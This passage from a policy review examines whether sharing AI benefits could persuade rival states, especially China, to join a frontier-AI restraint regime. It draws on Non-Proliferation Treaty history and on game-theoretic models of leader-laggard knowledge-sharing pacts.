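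Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections, and they do not see deterrence as a permanent alternative to agreement. They expect wary states to reject a voluntary halt unless those states can detect and stop violations. The more stable versions of their scheme include verification and enforcement. A rival that can inspect a project and halt it by treaty has less reason to attack it, so an offer of joint control could give China some of what it might otherwise try to get by force.

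### The risk of spreading dangerous capability

Generous offers could strengthen the programmes the regime wants to prevent. Dennis and colleagues write that wider access could help governments or terrorists misuse AI, for instance for intrusive surveillance or new biological weapons. They add that more resources could allow new developers to compete at the frontier, and the added competition might lead all developers to shorten their safety tests. They think either harm could be large enough to outweigh the international benefits.

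Dangerous uses of AI can be easy to discover. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the model predicted to be far more toxic. Poor countries, which benefit sharing is supposed to help, might suffer most from such misuse because they have fewer resources to respond. Oversight would also become harder as the number of users grew, since each might apply different security standards.

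Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that withholding technology can also do more harm than good if a non-proliferation regime reduces access without cutting it off. A state with little computing power and serious security fears may continue developing AI but skip safety work to keep up.

Every state benefits if its rival avoids an accident, so safety technology might seem the easiest thing to share. One Cold War test of this was the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have PALs too. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States was able to share such technology with other nuclear powers.

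Ding argues that the locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links (PALs), became harder to share as they became more complex. An American official could explain the basic idea of an early lock and leave Soviet engineers to make their own. Advanced locks are part of the warhead's design, so helping another country install them requires specialists from both countries to work closely together, and either side may learn the other's secrets. The United States told the Soviet Union about PALs in the 1960s, but it did not share the technology with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, although it had reasons to want their weapons secure.

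RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL case to AI. It suggests that the United States may again have an interest in making its competitors safer, but warns that technical help could advance China's AI capabilities. Some safety methods also make models more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, made them better at following instructions. RAND thinks it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting. It also finds that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, which is a reason to start before there is anything sensitive to share.

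*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reaches a similar view. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification despite their rivalry, and it considers shared protocols and methods for verifying AI agreements more suitable for cooperation than work that could expose secrets or advance capabilities. This answers the objection as far as safety knowledge is concerned, but the safest things to share are poor inducements; China, for example, would not give up its frontier programme for a better way to report accidents.

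For more valuable goods, the regime would need controls like those already described for chips and data centres. Dennis and colleagues add that cloud providers could classify what customers run on shared machines, to check that nobody is training a risky model. The strongest reply to the objection is that a state which has stopped frontier training and admitted inspectors is a safer recipient than one that is still racing. But that requires inspections to work before the sharing starts, and a rival will want some of the benefits before it stops training.

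### Dependence and coercion

The objections so far take the point of view of the regime's founders. Poorer states object that a conditional gift gives the donor power over them. Dennis and colleagues explain how a leading state could even create the need for its gift by restricting trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market. It could then offer to relax the restrictions for countries that sign an agreement preserving its advantage.

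Suppose, again with invented numbers, that open trade in AI is worth 40 to a country. The leading state imposes controls that reduce this to 25, then offers access worth 35 to countries that join. Joining is the sensible choice, but the country is still worse off than it was before the controls. Even if many countries signed, that would be poor evidence that the bargain was fair.

Dependence can also turn a good bargain into a bad one, because the provider can later threaten to withdraw the benefits to win concessions on an unrelated policy. Safety conditions could unintentionally have a similar effect. For example, monitoring devices in donated computers might prevent misuse, but they would also limit how the recipient could use the computers. Dennis and colleagues cite the NPT as a warning, because non-nuclear states accepted its restrictions for the sake of global security and have come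 to resent the lasting inequality.

Wiaterek and Snoeij question the word "sharing" because the arrangement may look more like dependency. They add that calling the proceeds "benefits" can hide that some of them were extracted from poorer countries. They point to global health, where countries provide genetic material for research but usually don't get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. The United Nations has also called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most poorer states have gained little from it. They think AI benefit sharing is on course to concentrate power further in the United States and China.

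The people who would receive the benefits have little say in the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN report on seven recent international AI initiatives outside the United Nations. The G7 countries, with 9 percent of the world's population, took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that states in the Global South would hesitate to trust an international monopoly because a few governments could capture it and exclude the rest.

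Supporters of benefit sharing can reply that refusing an offer wouldn't make these countries independent. Many already rely on foreign companies for their AI, and those companies can raise prices or leave. A treaty that guaranteed a service and gave recipients a vote might protect them better than a commercial contract. Dennis and colleagues recommend involving poorer countries in the design from the start. They also suggest beginning with digital infrastructure, which would be useful whatever happened to the agreement.

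This reply is weaker for a consolidation regime than for ordinary aid, because a successful regime would leave governments without a Chinese supplier to play off against an American one. Wiaterek and Snoeij ask whether India could use its position to demand better terms for other countries as well as itself. India was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, and they describe it as the largest open market for technology giants. Countries like India would have the most bargaining power before the regime was founded, while the United States and China were still competing for their business.

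## Whether civil nuclear help bought restraint

States without nuclear weapons had this kind of bargaining power in the 1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the NPT, and they used it to obtain a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Many researchers now treat that promise as a model for AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five security agreements and concluded that benefits can encourage states to take part, as with the IAEA's support for nuclear energy. But a treaty can offer benefits that don't change any state's decision. Civil nuclear help led to restraint only if some states joined because of it and then gave up weapons they would otherwise have sought.

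### How Article IV entered the treaty

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. China tested its first bomb the following year, and American officials began to fear losing control of the spread. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the two superpowers had agreed by the end of 1966 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. They had not yet offered those states anything in return.

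Many governments objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. The objectors included several countries that a 1958 US intelligence estimate had judged capable of developing nuclear weapons within ten years. The superpowers particularly wanted these countries to sign, but the countries knew that signing could harm their security and their economies. They insisted on guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology.

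Washington and Moscow began to revise the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. Article III now required inspections to avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the states inspected. Article IV's promise to share civil technology also dates from these revisions.

The superpowers were willing to share benefits with these same governments but would not accept binding limits on their own arsenals. Some of the governments proposed explicitly linking their own restraint to disarmament by the nuclear powers. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* explains that the American and Soviet negotiators refused, fearing that the link would prevent progress on either goal. By 1965 it was clear that the treaty would contain no specific disarmament steps.

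### Was it a bargain?

Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between the "haves" and the "have nots". The political scientist Dane Swango challenged that view in a 2014 article, arguing that the United States conceded very little in Article IV. It had given civil nuclear help before the treaty, and afterwards it still chose recipients according to its broader interests, including some states that had not joined. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviews Swango's article alongside other new histories of the treaty, and Gheorghe finds his argument compelling.

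Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, the promise was essential to winning over the states that would have to give up the bomb. They note that Swango himself describes non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies refusing to join a discriminatory system unless they got something in return. This is good evidence that Article IV helped to get the treaty agreed. But a benefit gives a state a lasting reason to belong only if it would get less by staying out, and at first states outside the treaty often got no less.

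Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that states that had legally renounced nuclear weapons were less likely than others to receive civil nuclear help, and that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive it. Suppliers used reactors and training to strengthen their allies and to support the enemies of their enemies. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this explanation on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000 and found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided the suppliers.

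Stafford and Trager cite a 2020 study by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who finds that after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some states to do so. According to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the United States made its nuclear exports conditional in 1978 on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries founded after the Indian test, adopted the same rule in 1992. Article IV became a much stronger inducement once suppliers stopped serving states that refused inspections.

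Article IV caused a separate problem because it leaves unclear whether the right to peaceful technology includes enrichment plants, which can make material for a bomb as well as reactor fuel. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes how this right has complicated American efforts to talk countries out of producing their own fuel. Sokolski, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's Untapped Potential to Prevent Proliferation*, thinks the usual reading is so generous that it is hard to see why the treaty deserves much support as a non-proliferation measure.

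### Did civil help spread the bomb?

Some of the help may have made weapons easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used his data on more than 2,000 agreements and found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

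Two other studies looked at particular kinds of help. Matthew Kroenig (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs or the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found a similar link for nuclear fuel cycle projects in the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance.

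A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil nuclear help, which complicates all three studies. Fuhrmann's own dissertation shows that such governments received more of it. Part of the correlation may therefore exist because the desire for a bomb led to the assistance, and researchers can't fully correct for a desire that governments try to hide.

Miller reached a different result by studying power reactors instead of agreements. He recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000, and whether it started a weapons programme that year.

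| Power reactors in the country | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| One or more operating | 0.17% |
| None operating | 0.25% |
| Operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% |

In the last two rows, the risk is more than twice as high for countries with reactors, but the percentages reflect only about 15 programme starts, four of them in countries with a reactor operating or under construction. One of the four, Iran, had suspended work on its reactor by the time its weapons programme began. After Miller adjusted for national wealth and industrial capacity, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity, by contrast, multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that did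 pursue weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without.

Miller suggests two reasons why reactors did not lead to more bombs. They attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a weapons programme alongside them is easier to detect. They also make sanctions more damaging. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most depended on imports that suppliers could stop. On this account, civil help restrained states by giving them something to lose, even if it had not persuaded them to renounce weapons.

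A government could avoid both risks by building weapons in secret without an energy programme. In 1983 the US Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought progress would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq acquired enrichment technology instead, largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

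Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. The agreements Fuhrmann counted include training and research reactors, which give a country knowledge without making it dependent on a steady supply of foreign fuel. More than 20 countries in his data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller left research reactors out, so his result doesn't show that they are safe to share. India used one to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller, arguing that civil cooperation may often have seriously hampered developing countries' ability to build nuclear weapons.

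### The selection problem

Persuading a state to join the treaty achieves little if the state was never going to build a bomb. States with no interest in nuclear weapons give up the least by signing, so members may show more restraint than non-members even if the treaty has no effect (a selection problem).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 states want nuclear weapons. Eight of those 20 sign the treaty, and so do 76 of the other 80. A quarter of the states that want weapons start a programme, and the share is the same among those that signed and those that didn't. Two of the 84 members and three of the 16 non-members therefore have programmes. The rate is nearly eight times higher among non-members, even though the treaty had no effect on which states started programmes.

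Selection can also make the treaty look less effective than it is. Iraq and Libya both joined and pursued weapons anyway. If access to technology attracts governments that secretly want a bomb, a simple comparison of members with non-members will understate how much the treaty restrains its members.

In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection by estimating how willing each government was to commit to treaties in general and comparing NPT members with similar non-members. They concluded that joining the NPT made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is stronger evidence than a raw comparison, but the method cannot fully account for governments that readily join treaties and also want a bomb.

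The wider literature is divided on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. Of the 13 quantitative studies in Fuhrmann and Lupu's review, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. These counts come from *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Its subtitle is a question about whether statistics can settle the matter.

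CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while bound by the treaty and its safeguards. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 but delayed inspections. Miller notes that by 1992 the IAEA's analysis suggested it had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

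The treaty could also have restrained states for reasons other than the promise of technology. CSIS describes two mechanisms that Fuhrmann and Lupu identify. Inspections reduce uncertainty about what other members are doing and make cheating riskier, while domestic politics can help hold a government to its commitment. Both could work in a treaty that offered no reactors.

### Protection and pressure

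Around 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees, which Emery-Xu and colleagues see as a substitute for a small state's own weapons, may explain much of this gap. Gavin argues that the superpowers cooperated because neither wanted other states, even its allies, to get the bomb, and that they relied on guarantees and threats of sanctions as well as the treaty. The guarantees worked against the treaty's promise of disarmament, because a superpower needed to keep more weapons to protect more allies.

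Security guarantees are hard to separate from pressure, because a protector can threaten to leave. In the 1970s the United States opposed exports of enrichment or plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in every case, either by preventing the exports or by strengthening the safeguards. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, and both gave up their weapons programmes. Civil nuclear trade gave the United States some influence over them, but the threat to withdraw protection surely gave it more.

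It is hard to estimate how much each of these influences contributed. In a 2014 collection of studies introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig, researchers were still assembling better data on security guarantees. Guarantees also cannot explain every decision. Sweden and Switzerland considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it, although neither belonged to a military alliance.

Rivals can restrain each other without being rewarded for it, as Argentina and Brazil did. Both remained outside the NPT until the 1990s. Tatiana Coutto, whose work Gavin and colleagues discuss, attributes their restraint to trust-building measures they developed together. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. However, neither had a bomb, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted one, so they may have given up less than China would under frontier AI restrictions.

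### West Germany, Egypt and India

West Germany is a fairly good example of an offer that worked. Britain agreed to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, with West Germany and the Netherlands, and the partnership became Urenco. John Krige's history, also discussed by Gavin and colleagues, shows that the United States supported the plan partly because it expected the plan to make West Germany more likely to sign the NPT. Britain also thought joint work would make it harder for West Germany to divert enriched uranium to weapons. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

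The offer was not the only reason. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it relied on American forces for its defence. The centrifuges probably made a binding commitment easier to accept, but they also spread the technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its weapons programme.

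Stafford and Trager name Egypt as a country that civil nuclear assistance helped persuade to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, when it hoped to buy power reactors from suppliers that required membership. This suggests the offer affected its decision to ratify. But Egypt's weapons effort had faded after its defeat by Israel in 1967, and its 1979 peace with Israel had brought it large amounts of American aid. The prospect of reactors mainly helped secure a formal promise from a country no longer making much effort to build a bomb. Construction of Egypt's first power reactor began only in 2022.

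India's suppliers gave their help before they had secured restraint. Canada provided a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India described its 1974 nuclear test as a peaceful explosion. India is one of Fuhrmann's two case studies of civil help contributing to a weapons programme.

The tougher conditions that followed didn't persuade India to join the treaty either. It had fought a war with China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb two years later. India tested weapons openly in 1998. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell it nuclear fuel and reactor parts anyway, largely to counter China's growing power. Because India regained access to the trade while keeping its weapons, other states had less reason to think exclusion would last.

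### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record gives some support for making offers to states without frontier AI programmes, provided that suppliers coordinate and refuse to supply states that reject their conditions. Before the 1990s, nuclear exporters often competed, and France and West Germany offered sensitive technology or looser safeguards to win contracts. An AI regime would face a similar problem as long as Chinese companies gave away capable models.

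India's case suggests that inspections should begin before a state receives anything it could use in a forbidden programme. Miller's results also suggest offering hosted services rather than training and equipment, though the provider could still miss a secret programme elsewhere, as American intelligence did in Iraq. The agreement should also list exactly which chips, models and training methods a member can expect, so that members cannot cite a general right to peaceful AI to claim the dangerous ones.

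Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons had a protector, no pressing need for a bomb, or both. Middle powers allied with the United States might accept limits on frontier AI for similar reasons. China has no such protector, so civil benefits would have to count for more in its decision than they did in West Germany's or Egypt's.

The larger problem is that the NPT never required a peer rival to disarm. Stafford and Trager compare the near-nuclear states of the 1960s to the laggard in an AI race, but the United States' peer rival was the Soviet Union, which helped write the treaty and kept its arsenal. The treaty also allowed the United States, Britain, France and China to keep theirs. China didn't join until 1992, after 28 years as a nuclear power.

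## When a lagging rival gains more by joining than by racing

No nuclear treaty rewarded a great power for dropping out of a race it was losing, so history offers little guidance on what such a deal would require. Stafford and Trager study the question with a formal model in which a leading state offers a laggard some of its AI discoveries if the laggard gives up research, and no outside authority can enforce the deal. They treat the nuclear treaty as a real case of this bargain.

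The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022. GovAI, the research centre that released it, lists it as a journal article on its publication list, *International institutions and agreements*, but no journal version seems to have appeared. Solving the game from its stated rules reproduces the result of the paper's main example.

### How the race works

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts G units ahead. In every period of the game, each state chooses whether to do research. Research produces a new unit of knowledge with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. It costs 1, and all other amounts in the model are multiples of that cost. An accident costs each state λ, whichever of them caused it.

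Transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race, arrives at a level of knowledge that neither state knows in advance. Each advance by the leading state has a probability θ of producing it. The winner receives τ in every later period, and the other state loses κ. A lagging state must catch up with the leader before it can win.

Each unit of ordinary knowledge is also worth α per period. The two states split equally the value of the units they both have, and the leader keeps the full value of the units only it has. If α is 0.9, the states have ten units in common, and the leader has two more, then the laggard earns 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 per period. The leader earns the same 4.5 plus 2 × 0.9 for its extra units, or 6.3.

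Now the leader makes another discovery. If it shares nothing, it has three exclusive units and earns 7.2. If it gives the laggard one of its older units, the states have eleven in common and the gap stays at two, so the leader earns 6.75 and the laggard 4.95. Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period and raises the laggard's by the same amount. The total is 11.7 either way, so the leader needs some other reason to share.

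### The pact

Under the pact, the laggard stops all research. The leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes, except that it shares nothing more once it makes the decisive discovery. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and both states go back to racing. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger.

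The threat is believable because the states would race anyway without an agreement. It also keeps its force over time, since the gap never changes under the pact and the laggard is as well placed to resume racing after twenty periods as it was at the start.

A laggard that joins the pact gives up little ordinary knowledge, because if it raced it would spend much of its effort rediscovering what the leader already knows. Under the pact, it receives the same kind of knowledge at nearly the same rate without paying for the research, and it causes no accidents of its own. It mainly gives up the chance to overtake the leader. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first and suffers fewer accidents.

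### An example in which only one gap works

Stafford and Trager's main example uses α = 0.9, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, τ = 1 and κ = 4. Each state expects to lose 0.25 per period to accidents for every state doing research (λφ = 0.25). The discount factor δ is 0.95, so a payoff next period is worth 95 percent of the same payoff now. With these numbers, the breakthrough under the pact takes an average of ten discoveries, or about 25 periods.

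Both states keep the pact only if the gap between them is exactly two. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

A leader that gives up 0.45 in every future period loses 0.45 / (1 − 0.95) = 9 in total. It will hand over a discovery only if it would lose more than 9 from the race that would follow a refusal, through extra accidents, a shrinking lead and the danger of losing the race. The table gives these values, calculated from the model's rules.

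| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the pact | Cost of a race to the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 12.3 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | 9.8 | Both keep the pact |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | 8.5 | Leader stops sharing |

The deal at a gap of two is fragile because the leader prefers it by only 0.8, less than the cost of one period's research. The deal is also not generous to the laggard, which still expects to lose the race and then pay 4 in every later period. The laggard accepts because racing would probably end the same way, and it would also have to pay for the research.

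If the penalty for losing is only 1 per period instead of 4, no deal is possible at any gap. The laggard would always leave the breakthrough to the leader because it has less to lose, but so does the leader. Even at a gap of one, the leader would lose only 7.8 from a race, less than the 9 it would lose by sharing the discovery. Stafford and Trager conclude that higher stakes can make cooperation easier, because a leader that badly fears losing will give up more to prevent a race.

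### Why a bigger lead can help or hurt

A laggard might accept a deal more readily the further behind it is, or even stop research without getting anything in return. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect and prove that it holds if and only if α is below a certain threshold. When ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a distant laggard stops because research is no longer worthwhile. When they are worth somewhat more, the laggard would continue, but the leader shares knowledge to make it stop, since the laggard's accidents would hurt them both. With the other numbers from the example, a distant laggard stops on its own if α is below about 0.33, and a distant leader is willing to share if α is below about 0.5.

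Above that threshold, a large lead no longer helps produce a deal. The laggard keeps doing research for ordinary discoveries however far behind it falls, and a leader that feels safe sees no reason to offer it anything to stop. A deal then requires a gap small enough to worry the leader but large enough to discourage the laggard, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one is decisive, and high stakes. If α is too high, no gap works. In the example, raising α from 0.9 to 1.1 rules out a deal. This second result rests partly on numerical calculations, so it is less certain than the first.

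Because of the Goldilocks effect, a regime may not win over a rival by worsening the rival's alternative to joining. Export controls that push China further behind would make it more willing to accept a given offer, but they might also make the United States less willing to offer anything.

A leader too far ahead to want to share might still agree if the laggard compensated it for its discoveries. At a gap of three in the example, the leader would need only 0.5 more to agree, while the laggard would gain 5.8 from the pact. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly suggests that a laggard could offer concessions to a leader uninterested in an equal agreement.

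### Why money can fail where knowledge works

The leader could pay the laggard to stop. Stafford and Trager find that cash works in some cases, including some in which sharing knowledge does not. Because a laggard that takes cash falls further behind with each new discovery, an unexpected event is also less likely to tempt it back into the race.

That widening gap can also destroy the deal. Suppose the states start two units apart, and a laggard five units behind would give up research without being paid. Once the gap reaches five, the leader has no reason to keep paying. At a gap of four, the laggard can see that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it does better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and won't pay at a gap of four. The same reasoning then rules out payment at a gap of three, and finally at two, so the states never make the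 deal. A single large payment at the start doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

Cash deals don't always unravel like this. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough that the laggard prefers to take them even though it knows they will stop. A knowledge-sharing pact works where a cash deal fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far away. The laggard can then predict fairly well when the leader would stop paying, while the pact could run for a long time.

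Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard, though they do not model it. A state that can only use a model through an API learns little about how to build one, so it would probably fall behind much as a state compensated in cash would. A dividend from a joint project has the same weakness if the project's staff and methods stay with the leader. Sharing training methods would be risky for the leader because it would preserve the laggard's ability to race.

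### If one side can cheat in secret

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in an extension called Hidden Research, which lets the laggard do research secretly while accepting the leader's discoveries. A laggard that cheats can't fall further behind, because the leader keeps sharing its discoveries. But it can't openly use what it discovers in secret, because technology more advanced than anything the leader had shared would reveal the cheating. An accident would also reveal it and end the pact.

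Whether the laggard gains by cheating depends on the model's parameters. If the leader expects it to cheat, the leader never starts to share. The laggard stays honest, even though nobody can check, when the breakthrough is probably many periods away or when accidents are likely or severe, because a secret programme is then not worth running for a small chance at the prize. In some cases the laggard would stay honest even if it could never be caught, because it already gets ordinary discoveries for free.

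In another extension, the laggard can't tell when the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises one older unit every K periods. The gap between them then varies with the leader's luck. After a long run without discoveries, the leader may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard, unable to distinguish bad luck from cheating, goes back to racing. Stafford and Trager still find values for which the states would sign, mostly when discoveries are neither too rare nor too common.

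These extensions weaken the claim that no deal is possible without perfect inspections, but they don't show that a government would sign with no inspections at all. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating, and they think hiring and purchases would probably reveal a big secret programme.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are less optimistic about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two companies that can each race or pause, and that share the risk of a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. If a company's internal systems stay hidden until release, it can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a secret advance brings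 profits after a delay, so the temptation to cheat depends heavily on how long the delay is.

### When narrowing the gap makes a race worse

The pact holds the gap constant, but a more generous transfer would narrow it, and a leak might too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a preliminary draft, models what happens when a laggard catches up. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. States learn over time, and at the highest level of knowledge the technology becomes safe.

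The effect of catching up depends on how much the states hate losing to each other, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity, and on how well the laggard's current technology works. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard holds back while it is behind. Helping it catch up then raises the risk of disaster, because both states start using the technology before it is fully safe.

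When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the risk instead falls as the laggard catches up. While it is behind, it is willing to gamble on technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

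Sharing safety research can backfire in a similar way. In an example with low enmity, if each use of the most capable version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back while one is ahead. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both use that version at every stage of the race. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A much larger improvement would make everyone safer, so the regime might do better to keep a small advance to itself until it had more to share.

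Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, which earned more money but carried a growing risk of a personal setback. Players tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. But the experiment's planned tests found nothing significant, and these patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han added afterwards. The patterns are a reason to take seriously the possibility that a lagging state would take desperate risks, but the experiment did not measure how governments behave.

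*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a result closer to the usual intuition. It models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race. At some wider gaps, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A regime that slowed down for safety could create this situation, and would then have to make an offer to the state still racing.

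### Testing the assumptions

The Stafford and Trager model has only two states. Roussel and colleagues defend the same simplification in their model on the grounds that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. Using two states is reasonable for modeling the race, but less so for modeling a deal to end it. A leader that shares discoveries with one laggard may have to make the same offer to the next, and the risk of leaks grows each time. Companies make most of the discoveries, so the leading government would also have to force its own firms to give older methods to foreign competitors. Stafford and Trager apply their model to private research only where the state can control access to the results, for example through export controls.

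They also assume that a laggard runs no risk by using a discovery it receives, because the leader has already tested it. This is plausible for accidents caused by bad design, but much less so for misuse, since a method that the leader uses safely may help someone else build a weapon.

A bigger problem for a consolidation regime is that the leader always keeps the final prize. The game ends at the breakthrough, so the laggard can't bargain over what the leader does next, and losing is just as bad for it whether or not it cooperated. A government that expects losing to mean foreign domination may not accept those terms, even if racing looks worse on average.

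A leader would have more to offer if it could promise to make losing less harmful to the laggard. At a gap of one in the example, the laggard refuses the pact when the harm from losing is 4 per period. It would accept if cooperating reduced that harm to 3.5, and the leader would still want the deal if it gave up less than about 0.38 per period. A security guarantee might meet this condition, because a promise not to attack can be worth a lot to the laggard and require little of a leader that had no plans to attack. But the leader would have to keep the promise after it had won, when the laggard could no longer threaten to race.

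The states must also agree on how large the gap is. In the example, an error of one unit in either direction would ruin the deal, and nobody knows how to count units of AI knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead hand over all research completed before a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule. Both would be easier to write into a treaty than a count of discoveries, although the number of important ideas in a year's research can vary widely.

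Gan shows that reasonable measures of the gap between a leader and a follower can give different results. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. During a mutual pause the capability gap stays the same, but both states may keep adding chips. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months after two. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the beginning, a six-month calendar lag would mean a catch-up time of only 4.4 months. Likewise, a laggard that kept building data centres under a knowledge-sharing pact could shorten its catch-up time enough to switch from preferring cooperation to preferring a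 race, even if it made no new discoveries.

Measuring the gap between rivals more accurately would not always make a race safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. Open information is therefore usually safer than secrecy, except in races where a small lead is very likely to bring victory. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory whose public warning about a dangerous capability also reveals its progress to a competitor, which may respond by investing sooner. A leader that handed over its discoveries on a schedule would reveal even more.

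### The United States and China in 2026

Nobody can convert the available comparisons into the model's units, so they don't show whether China is now at the gap that permits a deal. The lags of open-weight models described earlier vary widely with the test and exclude any stronger systems that American companies have kept private, so the gap that matters may be larger than it looks to the Chinese government.

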